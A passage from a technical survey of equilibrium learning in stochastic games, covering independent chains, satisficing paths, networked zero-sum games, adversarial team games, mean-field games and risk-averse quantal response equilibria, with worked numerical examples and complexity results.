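| Etesami | natural gradients, policies fixed during sampling | 1/ε⁴, plus fixed errors |
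| Etesami | natural gradients, an update every round | 1/ε^7.5, plus fixed errors |

The table shows only the dependence on ε, and Etesami's rows concern an average over time. Etesami's main application is congestion games in which each resource has its own state, such as a machine that receives jobs from many dispatchers. An earlier method for these games needed a central computer to solve a large one-round game at every step.

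### Players with separate states

*Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2022) studies games in which each player's actions affect only that player's own state, but rewards may depend on the states and actions of all players. Players cannot see one another's states or actions. Energy management in smart grids is one example. Etesami's players maximise long-run average payoffs instead of discounted payoffs.

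Finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is still PPAD-hard, because the case where each player has only one state reduces to an ordinary one-round game. But the problem is simpler when written in terms of ρᵢ(s, b), the long-run share of rounds in which player i is in private state s and chooses b. The possible ρᵢ form a convex set described by linear equations and inequalities, and dividing ρᵢ(s, b) by the total share of s gives the policy's probability of choosing b in s. Because the players' state chains are independent, the long-run share of any combination of states and actions is the product of the players' shares. Each player's payoff is therefore linear in their own ρᵢ, as in a one-round game with mixed actions.

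This step would fail under discounting. If two players both start in state A and move to B for good after one round, each spends a discounted share of 0.1 in A at γ = 0.9. The share they spend there together is also 0.1, not the product 0.01.

In Etesami's algorithm, each player updates ρᵢ by mirror descent, a low-regret relative of gradient play, using only the rewards that player receives. For general rewards, the guarantee applies to the players' gains averaged over the whole run, so it does not ensure that any single profile is an approximate equilibrium.

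If the game is socially concave, the average of the players' ρᵢ over the run is an ε-equilibrium after a polynomial number of episodes. A game is socially concave if some weighted sum of the payoffs is concave in all the players' choices together and each player's payoff is convex in the others' choices. Convexity implies that a deviation earns no more against the others' average behaviour than it earned on average during the run, and concavity implies that the weighted sum of payoffs at the average profile is at least its average during the run. Together with low regret, these two facts bound every player's gain from deviating.

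### Utilities that are not sums of rewards

Some goals, such as imitating an expert, visiting all states equally often or avoiding risk, depend on a player's whole pattern of visits to states and cannot be written as a sum of rewards. Ian Gemp and co-authors introduced convex Markov games for such goals in 2025. In these games, each player's utility is a concave function of that player's discounted frequencies of state-action pairs. Barakat and colleagues extended the model to utilities that also depend on the other players' frequencies.

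The Bellman equation no longer holds, and a player's best replies need not form a convex set of policies, so the argument of Fink and Takahashi fails. Gradient domination still holds. Because a concave function lies below its tangent, the gain from a large change in a player's shares is at most the gain computed with the utility's current slope. That slope assigns a fixed number to each state and action, as a reward does, so the performance-difference formula applies.

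The rest points of gradient play are equilibria if every state has positive initial probability. The projected gradient step is a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and an equilibrium therefore exists. Ordinary stochastic games are a special case, so this gives a new existence proof for them that uses neither Bellman optimality equations nor sets of best replies. When the utilities have a common potential, the gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε² updates to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

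Barakat and colleagues also claim that the equilibrium does not depend on which start distribution of this kind we choose, and that an equilibrium from every state therefore exists. This cannot be true in general. Suppose a single player moves between two states and has utility 1 − 4(d−½)², where d is the discounted share of time spent in state 1, so the player wants to split that time equally. At γ = 0.9, a player who starts in state 1 achieves this only if the probability of leaving state 1 exceeds that of leaving state 2 by exactly 1/9. A player who starts in state 2 needs the opposite, and no stationary policy does both. Always moving loses only 0.003 in utility from either start, but this example has no exact equilibrium from every state.

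### Staying put when content

Gradient play fails in the hiding game because players keep reacting to one another. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) defines an ε-satisficing path as a sequence of stationary profiles in which no player changes policy while their policy is within ε of a best reply. Other players may switch to any policy, including a worse one, so they can search more freely than in gradient play. Once a path reaches an ε-equilibrium, no player changes policy again.

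Such a path can reach an ε-equilibrium from any starting profile if the game is symmetric, meaning that all players have the same actions and discount factor and that swapping two players changes only their names. The proof follows a group of players who use the same policy. By symmetry, either all of them are content or none are. If none are, they all copy the policy of a player outside the group. If all are, a discontented player outside the group copies theirs. The group grows at every step until the players reach an ε-equilibrium or all use one policy and are all discontented. In the second case, all players are free to change policy, so they can jump to an ε-equilibrium together.

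In a two-player game without symmetry, the only difficult case is when one player is content and the other is not. If the discontented player can change strategy in a way that leaves both discontented, both can then jump to an equilibrium. Otherwise, the discontented player can move gradually toward a best reply while the other stays content throughout.

These paths are useful because players can follow them without knowing where they lead. In the algorithm of Yongacoglu and colleagues, all policies stay fixed during long phases. In each phase, every player uses Q-learning to estimate the best payoff available, and also estimates the payoff of their current policy. At the end of the phase, a player whose policy falls short of the best payoff by more than ε plus a small tolerance picks a new policy from a finite grid, sometimes at random. The other players keep theirs.

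In symmetric games, if the phases are long enough and all players use the same sufficiently fine grid, then in each late enough phase the profile is an ε-equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out a fishing ground that never recovers. The guarantee also holds for games with identical rewards and exact potential games. The paper does not extend it to all two-player games, because it is unclear whether the paths still exist under the restriction to a grid.

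In a simulation with two players, two states and γ = 0.8, the players were at an ε-equilibrium in 5.6 per cent of 250 runs in the first phase and 91.2 per cent in the fiftieth. Each phase lasted 50,000 rounds. The ε was large enough that a player could be content while earning as little as about 80 per cent of the best available payoff.

The theorem gives no bound on the time to reach equilibrium, so it doesn't conflict with the hardness theorems. If ten players each choose among 11 probabilities of taking, the grid has 2.6 × 10¹⁰ profiles, and in the worst case the last jump to equilibrium has to hit the right one by chance. The resource game with ten players and a low ε would be easy, at least if a depleted resource could recover with a tiny probability. Taking is the best reply to whatever the others do, so each player settles as soon as they try it. At ε = 0.03, everyone restraining is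 also an approximate equilibrium, and players who reach it stay there too.

Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024), in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, proved that every finite one-round game, with any number n of players, has a path to an exact equilibrium. Along this path, discontented players first change policy to make others discontented. If this leaves nobody content, all the players can move to an equilibrium together. If some players stay content whatever the others do, the discontented players move to an equilibrium among themselves, and by continuity the rest are still content. The path has at most n profiles after the first.

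The proof uses the fact that a player's payoff in a one-round game is linear in each player's probabilities. In a stochastic game, changing a policy at several states at once does not affect the payoff linearly, and Yongacoglu and colleagues left open whether the result holds there for three or more players, though they expected that it does. The result requires randomised policies even in one-round games. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-player game in which, from some starting points, paths restricted to deterministic policies never reach the only deterministic equilibrium. In that game, whenever exactly two players are content, the third can become content only by making one of them discontent.

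Simpler searches are enough when players' interests coincide. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) presents a method in which players remember the best results of recent phases and stay dissatisfied while they do worse. In games where all players prefer the same joint policies, the method leads them to those policies and not just to some equilibrium. A version of the method finds an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, where a series of best replies by single players can lead from any deterministic profile to an equilibrium.

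In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026), each player updates a fast estimate of action values, a slower policy and a still slower estimate of state values in every round, without dividing play into phases. The players converge to an approximate equilibrium if they all share one reward or if there are only two players and their interests are opposed. The error is proportional to how often they explore at random. The rule is the same in both cases, so players need not know which kind of game they are in.

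Exploration can also decide which equilibrium players reach. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyses players who experiment less when their payoffs are higher. As experiments become rare, the players spend almost all phases at ε-equilibria, and if they all respond to their payoffs in the same way, they settle on the ε-equilibria that maximise the payoff of the worst-off player. In a recovering version of the resource game with five players, this rule would favour all-restrain over all-take. With ten players, all-restrain is not an exact equilibrium, but at ε = 0.03 the rule would still favour it because all-take gives everyone a fifth as much.

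## Networks, teams and large populations, 2018 to 2026

Many players can find a Nash equilibrium with a reasonable amount of computation in potential games, and also in some games where players interact only in pairs, a team faces one opponent, or each player's reward arises in one place. When a game has a very large population of similar players, one can solve a much smaller problem instead of the full game.

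### Zero-sum contests on a network

Zero-sum games with three players are at least as hard as two-player games with general rewards, so being zero-sum is not enough to make a game with many players easy. In 2023, two groups independently found further conditions that help. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, place the players on a network and impose three conditions:

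- In each state, player i's reward is a sum of terms rᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ), one for each neighbour j.
- The rewards of all players always add up to the same constant.
- The transition probabilities are a weighted sum of single-player effects, P(s′ | s, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ(s)·Pⱼ(s′ | s, aⱼ), with weights that add up to 1.

The third condition holds if chance picks player j with probability wⱼ(s) and j's action alone then determines the next state. The resource game satisfies it, because the probability of collapse equals the probability that a randomly picked player is a taker. The game violates the second condition, because total rewards depend on how many players take. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) treats the special case in which one player controls the transitions in each state, and that player can differ between states.

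Under these conditions, players can turn a coarse correlated equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium by dropping the shared signal. Let σ be an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players draw a joint action from a distribution that depends only on the state and perhaps the round. Let πᵢ be player i's marginal policy, which chooses each action with the same probability as σ but independently of the other players.

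Suppose player i ignores the signal and follows some other policy ρ. The reward of i is a sum of pairwise terms, so its average depends on how often each neighbour uses each action and not on how the neighbours' actions are correlated. The same is true of the transition probabilities. Player i therefore gets exactly as much from ρ against the coordinated players as against players who randomise independently. Let bᵢ be the most that i can get in this way. Since σ is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, bᵢ is at most Vᵢ(σ) + ε. The payoffs under σ add up to some constant K, and so do the payoffs under π, so

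Σᵢ ( bᵢ − Vᵢ(π) ) ≤ K + nε − K = nε.

Each term on the left is the most that one player can gain by deviating from π. No term is negative, so none exceeds nε, and π is an nε-Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Panageas prove this bound with a nonlinear programme like the one in Herings and Peeters. Park and colleagues prove a bound of (n+1)ε/(1−γ) for their wider class, but the argument above uses only their three conditions, so the smaller bound nε holds for that class too.

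The third condition is essential. In an example by Kalogiannis and Panageas, two players each choose whether to grab 1/20. If both grab in the first round, each loses 1/2 in the second. Otherwise they may grab again in the second round, and then the game ends. A third player has no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two rewards. Suppose a signal tells exactly one of the two players to grab in each round, with equal probability. Each then expects 1/20 in total, and neither can do better by ignoring the signal. Without the signal, if each grabs independently with probability 1/2 in each round, both grab in the first round with probability 1/4, and each expects −13/160. A player who instead grabs only in the second round gets 1/20, so these marginal policies are far from an equilibrium. The loss depends on both players' first-round actions jointly, so it cannot be written as a sum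 of single-player effects.

Kalogiannis and Panageas conclude that each state must have a single controlling player, but Park and colleagues use mixtures to show that several players may influence a transition if their effects are additive.

### What this makes easy, and what stays hard

To get an ε-Nash equilibrium from sampled play, the players can run SPoCMAR to find a time-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of ε/n. The smaller error multiplies the algorithm's sample bound by n³, or 1,000 for ten players. The players then need no shared signal, because each can independently draw one of their own past actions. V-learning would not work here because its policies depend on the history.

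If the players know the game, they can also work backward from the last round and solve one zero-sum network game for each state and round. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) replaces these separate solutions with a single process in which all players repeatedly shift probability toward actions with higher estimated values. A small bonus for randomness gives every stage game exactly one equilibrium, where there might otherwise be many. The last profile is an ε-equilibrium after on the order of n²H³·ln A/ε updates, where n is the number of players, A is the number of actions per player, H is the number of rounds and each pairwise reward lies between −1 and 1. For ten players with five actions, 30 rounds and an error of 0.5 in total reward, that is about 9 million updates, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. Each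 player must know the rewards and transition probabilities and see the others' current policies.

Park and colleagues prove that for some constant ε, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium from every state is PPAD-hard at γ = 1/2 if the network contains a triangle or a path through four players. To see why a triangle is enough, take any two-player turn-based game and add a bystander with no choices. In a state where player 1 moves, all rewards depend on player 1's action alone. Player 1's interaction with player 2 can therefore give player 2 the original reward, and the interaction with the bystander can make up the difference in player 1's reward. The same construction works with the roles swapped in states where player 2 moves. The new game satisfies all three conditions, and its stationary equilibria are those of the original game. Park and colleagues also proved the corresponding result for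 a start distribution under the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, and it now holds without that assumption.

The only connected networks without a triangle or a path through four players are stars, in which one central player faces all the others. With at least three players, the central player must also control all transitions. An outer player's action then affects only their own contest with the centre, so each does best by minimising the centre's reward from that contest. Together they act like a single opponent without coordinating. A version of Shapley's contraction applies to the centre's payoffs, and iterating it finds a stationary equilibrium efficiently when γ is fixed.

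The general method for stars does not apply to every game whose rewards form a star. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a security game, a group of attackers acting as one player faces many users. Each user chooses an address, and the attackers choose which addresses to attack. The rewards form a star, but the security of an address rises with use, so the users' choices change the state. Each user's future payoff then depends on what the other users do, which adds links between the users and rules out the method.

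### A team against one adversary

In an adversarial team game, n players receive the same reward and one adversary receives the opposite. The team members choose their actions independently, without a shared signal, so we cannot treat them as one player with many actions. The game is a two-player zero-sum game if n = 1, and a common-reward game if the adversary has only one action. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gave the first polynomial-time method for finding stationary ε-equilibria of these games.

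Let φ(x) be the most the adversary can get when the team uses the stationary profile x. The method has three steps:

1. Each team member moves a small step in the direction that lowers the adversary's payoff, and the adversary switches to a best reply. They repeat this T times.
2. The method picks a profile x̂ from the sequence at which φ is nearly stationary, meaning that no small change of x̂ lowers φ at an appreciable rate.
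3. A linear programme computes a policy for the adversary that makes the pair an approximate equilibrium.

The hiding game shows why the third step is necessary. The team has one member, who hides behind the first door with probability p. The adversary guesses a door, and φ(p), the larger of p and 1−p, is smallest at p = 1/2, where both guesses are best replies. But if the adversary always guesses the first door, the hider gains by always choosing the second. At p = 1/2 the two branches of φ have slopes 1 and −1, which cancel when weighted equally. Those weights are the adversary's equilibrium probabilities. With many states, the linear programme finds weights on the adversary's actions in each state that balance the slopes for all team members at once.

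Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and payoffs do not include the factor 1−γ. If ε is on the normalised scale, the number of updates is

T = 512·S⁸·D⁴·(ΣAₖ + B)⁴ / ( (1−γ)⁸·ε⁴ ),

where ΣAₖ adds up the team members' numbers of actions, B is the adversary's number and D is a mismatch coefficient of the kind that appears in gradient play. The number of actions enters as a sum instead of a product, so the cost is polynomial in n if the players can evaluate expected rewards and transitions without the full table. It is still enormous. With ten team members, two actions for everyone, two states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3 × 10²² updates even if D = 1. The equilibrium condition holds from a start distribution that gives every state positive weight. The method also works when the team members have different rewards but share a potential for each policy of the adversary.

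The linear programme needs the rewards and transitions that the adversary faces. Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas (2024), in *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, avoid this by subtracting from the adversary's payoff a small multiple of the sum of the squared discounted frequencies with which it uses each action in each state. The adversary then has a single best pattern of play, which already approximately balances the team's incentives, and φ has no kinks. The players can find an ε-Nash equilibrium by gradient steps from sampled play, with a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, the number of states, the players' total number of actions, 1/(1−γ), the mismatch coefficient and the inverse of the smallest starting probability. The team and the adversary take turns learning, but they never observe each other's actions.

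The guarantee for one adversary does not extend to two. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, prove that computing an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players on each side, even in one-round games and even if ε shrinks only polynomially. With one adversary, finding an equilibrium with exponentially small ε is complete for CLS, the class of problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS, its counterpart for local search. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that this holds even for a team of two.

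| Team sizes in a one-round game | Error ε | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | exact | polynomial time |
| Two or more against one | one over a polynomial | polynomial time |
| Two or more against one | exponentially small | CLS-complete |
| Two or more against two or more | one over a polynomial | PPAD-complete |

Whether two-against-two games are also hard at a constant error is open. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the same hardness for larger teams, even when the common reward is a sum of pairwise terms. In a zero-sum network game, the players' pairwise rewards must add up to a constant. Here they do not, because two teammates gain or lose together from a term that involves them both.

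### Turn-based games in which rewards stay local

The hardness proofs for turn-based games, such as Hansen and Nie's, depend on players directly affecting one another's rewards. Jin and colleagues ruled this out and found a case that can be solved in polynomial time. In this case, each player receives rewards at only one state, which that player controls, and all the rewards have the same sign.

In the basic version, each player controls exactly one state, so there are as many states as players. Suppose all rewards are positive. Player i's payoff from state i is the average reward there, rᵢ(πᵢ), times the expected discounted number of visits to that state, times 1−γ. By Cramer's rule, the number of visits is a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is det(I − γP̄), and the numerator is the determinant of the same matrix without row i and column i. Player i's policy affects only row i,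 so the numerator does not depend on it. It follows that

Φ(π) = Σⱼ ln rⱼ(πⱼ) − ln det(I − γP̄)

changes by exactly as much as the logarithm of player i's payoff when i alone changes policy. The payoffs themselves need not have a potential, but their logarithms do, and a player who raises one raises the other. If all rewards are negative, the same function works with the opposite sign.

For example, suppose two players each control a state. A player who keeps gets 0.5 and play stays in the same state, while a player who sends gets 1 and play moves to the other player's state. At γ = 0.9, each player's payoff starting from their own state is 0.5 if both keep and 0.526 if both send. A player who sends while the other keeps has a payoff of 0.1. Φ is 3.22 if both keep, 1.66 if both send and 1.61 if one keeps and one sends. If both send and one player switches to keeping, that player's payoff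 falls from 0.526 to 0.5, and both its logarithm and Φ fall by 0.05. Both keeping and both sending are equilibria, and each is a local maximum of Φ.

Players can therefore take turns switching to a better deterministic policy, and if they switch only when this raises their payoff by more than 1 per cent, each switch raises Φ by at least ln 1.01. The determinant lies between (1−γ)ⁿ and (1+γ)ⁿ, so with a hundred players, rewards between 0.5 and 1 and γ = 0.9, Φ has a range of at most 364. The players therefore stop after fewer than 37,000 switches, and nobody can then gain more than 0.01 by changing policy. This holds from any starting state, because a player's payoff from elsewhere is their payoff from their own state times a factor that they cannot influence. Jin and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an exact equilibrium when the transitions are deterministic.

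### Large populations of similar players

When the population is very large, players can solve a simplified game in which no single player affects the others, instead of finding an equilibrium of the actual game as in all the games above. Suppose each of n players has a private state x, such as a location, from a finite set of size S₀. A player's reward r(x, a, m) and the distribution p(· | x, a, m) of their next private state depend on their current private state x, their action a, and the fraction m of players in each private state. The state of the whole game is the list of all private states. With two private states and a hundred players, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists.

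In the limit of infinitely many players, chance averages out and m follows a predictable sequence m₀, m₁, m₂, …. A mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy and such a sequence, where the policy is a best reply for a single player who takes the sequence as given, and the sequence results if everyone uses the policy. The policy depends only on the player's own state and, in general, the round.

Naci Saldi, Tamer Başar and Maxim Raginsky proved in 2018 that discounted mean-field games have an equilibrium under continuity conditions. They also proved that for every ε > 0, having every player use the equilibrium policy is an ε-equilibrium of the n-player game once n is large enough. This holds when players can deviate only to rules based on the round and their own state. The result covers very general state spaces but gives no bound on how large n must be.

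With finitely many private states and smooth rewards and transitions, one can find a rate. Measure the distance between two sets of fractions by the sum of their absolute differences. Suppose that when m changes by a distance d, rewards change by at most L·d and transition distributions by at most M·d. The players' initial states are independent draws from m₀, and all of them follow the mean-field policy except perhaps one. In every round, chance moves the actual fractions away from their expected values by √(S₀/n) on average, and the one deviating player adds at most 2/n. Let c = √(S₀/n) + 2/n. An existing gap can also grow by a factor of 1+M from one round to the next, because the players respond to the actual fractions. If E is the discounted average gap between the actual fractions and the limit, then

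E ≤ c + γ(1+M)·E, so E ≤ c / (1 − γ(1+M)),

as long as γ(1+M) is below 1. Blackwell's summation over rounds turns this gap into a bound on payoffs. No player can gain more than

( 2L + γM/(1−γ) ) · c / (1 − γ(1+M)),

even by observing everybody's state. If the population does not affect transitions, M is 0, the gap never accumulates and the bound is simply 2Lc, whatever the discount factor.

Suppose n boats fish on two grounds, and a boat's reward is 1 minus the fraction of boats on its ground. In each round, a boat can stay or move to the other ground. If each boat starts on a random ground and moves with probability 0.1 in each round, then as n goes to infinity, half the boats are on each ground in every round. Both grounds then give a reward of 0.5, so this is a mean-field equilibrium. With 100 boats, the numbers on the two grounds are usually unequal, and a boat that sees where the others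 are can head for the emptier ground. With γ = 0.9, it gains 0.029 by doing so, or 0.0029 if there are 10,000 boats. The bound with L = 1/2 gives 0.16 and 0.014, which is about five times the actual gain, but it shrinks at the right rate, 1/√n.

This equilibrium holds only from the start distribution. If all the boats begin on the same ground and follow the policy, they spread out slowly, and a boat that leaves immediately gains about 0.2, regardless of the number of boats. That start would need a different mean-field policy.

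The constant grows quickly with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) when the population affects transitions. The table shows how many players the bound requires for ε = 0.1 with two private states and L = 1/2.

| Effect of the population on transitions, M | Discount factor γ | Players needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | about 240 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | about 140,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | about 120 million |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | no guarantee |

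In some games, an equilibrium of the infinite-population limit is a poor approximate equilibrium even with a million players. Suppose each player is on the left or the right. If a fraction ½ + d is on the left, each player is on the left in the next round with probability ½ + 2d, cut off at 0 and 1, whatever they do. In each round, a player chooses between a safe reward of 0.1 and a bet that pays 2|d|. In the limit, a population that starts evenly split stays evenly split, so the safe reward is always better. With a million players, the initial imbalance is typically about 0.0005. It doubles every round, so after about ten rounds everyone is on the same side and the bet pays 1. At γ = 0.9, about a third of the total discount weight still remains, and a player who then switches to the bet gains about 0.3. With a trillion players the gain is still about 0.1. Batuhan Yardim, Artur Goldman and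 Niao He proved in 2024 that this kind of failure can occur even when rewards and transitions are smooth.

They also proved that finding a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete under such smoothness conditions. The difficulty already appears when a player's action is the choice of their next private state and the reward in state x is Σ_y R(x, y)·m(y), where m(y) is the fraction of players in state y. The choice affects only the next round's reward, so from the second round on, m must be a symmetric equilibrium of the two-player game with payoff table R, and finding one is PPAD-complete. In the mean-field limit, the problem no longer grows with the number of players, but it is still at least as hard as solving a two-player game with general rewards.

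Two kinds of condition make the limit problem easier. The first is that the population affects rewards and transitions weakly and players respond smoothly, which makes alternately updating the policy and the fractions a contraction. The second, introduced by Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, is that players prefer less crowded states, as the boats do. Under this second condition, simple learning rules converge to a mean-field equilibrium if transitions do not depend on the population.

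### Players who are cautious and imprecise

The last approach keeps the game general and changes what counts as a solution. The smoothed solution that Gonzales and colleagues learn from samples comes from work by Eric Mazumdar and co-authors, published in 2025. They call it a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. In one common version for one-round games, player i values a mixed action πᵢ at

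Cᵢ(πᵢ) = −(1/τ)·ln E[ exp(−τ·uᵢ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) ],

where the average runs over the other players' actions. This is below the expected payoff, and the difference grows with the risk aversion τ. The player then maximises Cᵢ plus 1/λ times the entropy of πᵢ, which rewards randomness. In equilibrium, every player does this against the others' actual policies.

Player i's valuation is also what i would get if an imaginary opponent chose the distribution of the other players' actions to hurt i, with a penalty for departing from their true behaviour. Giving every player such an opponent turns the game into one with 2n players. Mazumdar and co-authors show that if the players are sufficiently risk-averse and imprecise, a coarse correlated equilibrium of the larger game yields the solution. The problem then becomes easier, because no-regret learning finds the solution. The condition depends only on the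 players' risk aversion and imprecision, not on the payoffs. The method extends to stochastic games of fixed length by backward induction.

Such a solution is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, but often a poor one. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Cᵢ falls short of the expected payoff by at most τ/8 (Hoeffding's lemma), and imprecision costs a player with A actions at most ln(A)/λ, as on the logit path. A player therefore cannot gain more than

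τ/8 + ln(A)/λ

in expected payoff by deviating. With two actions, τ = 0.08 and λ = 69, this is 0.02. In a discounted stochastic game where players apply the rule to the stage game in every round, the errors add up to at most (τ/8 + ln(A)/λ)/(1−γ), or 0.2 at γ = 0.9, plus the weight of any rounds they do not plan.

Under PPAD-ETH, players cannot always compute the solution in polynomial time with parameters that keep the error bound τ/8 + ln(A)/λ below any fixed ε < 1. Doing so would give them an ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, which the theorem of Deng and colleagues from October 2026 rules out once there are enough players. In large general games, the parameters that guarantee fast computation therefore give a bound that guarantees almost nothing about Nash equilibrium.

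Part of the gap reflects a difference in preferences rather than a failure to optimise. At τ = 1, a player values an even chance of 0 or 1 at 0.38, and so prefers a certain 0.4 even though the gamble has an expected payoff of 0.5. Under the Nash criterion, this choice is a mistake of 0.1. Mazumdar and co-authors found that their equilibria capture how people played in several two-player experiments, so the risk-averse solution may predict human behaviour better even where it is far from a Nash equilibrium.
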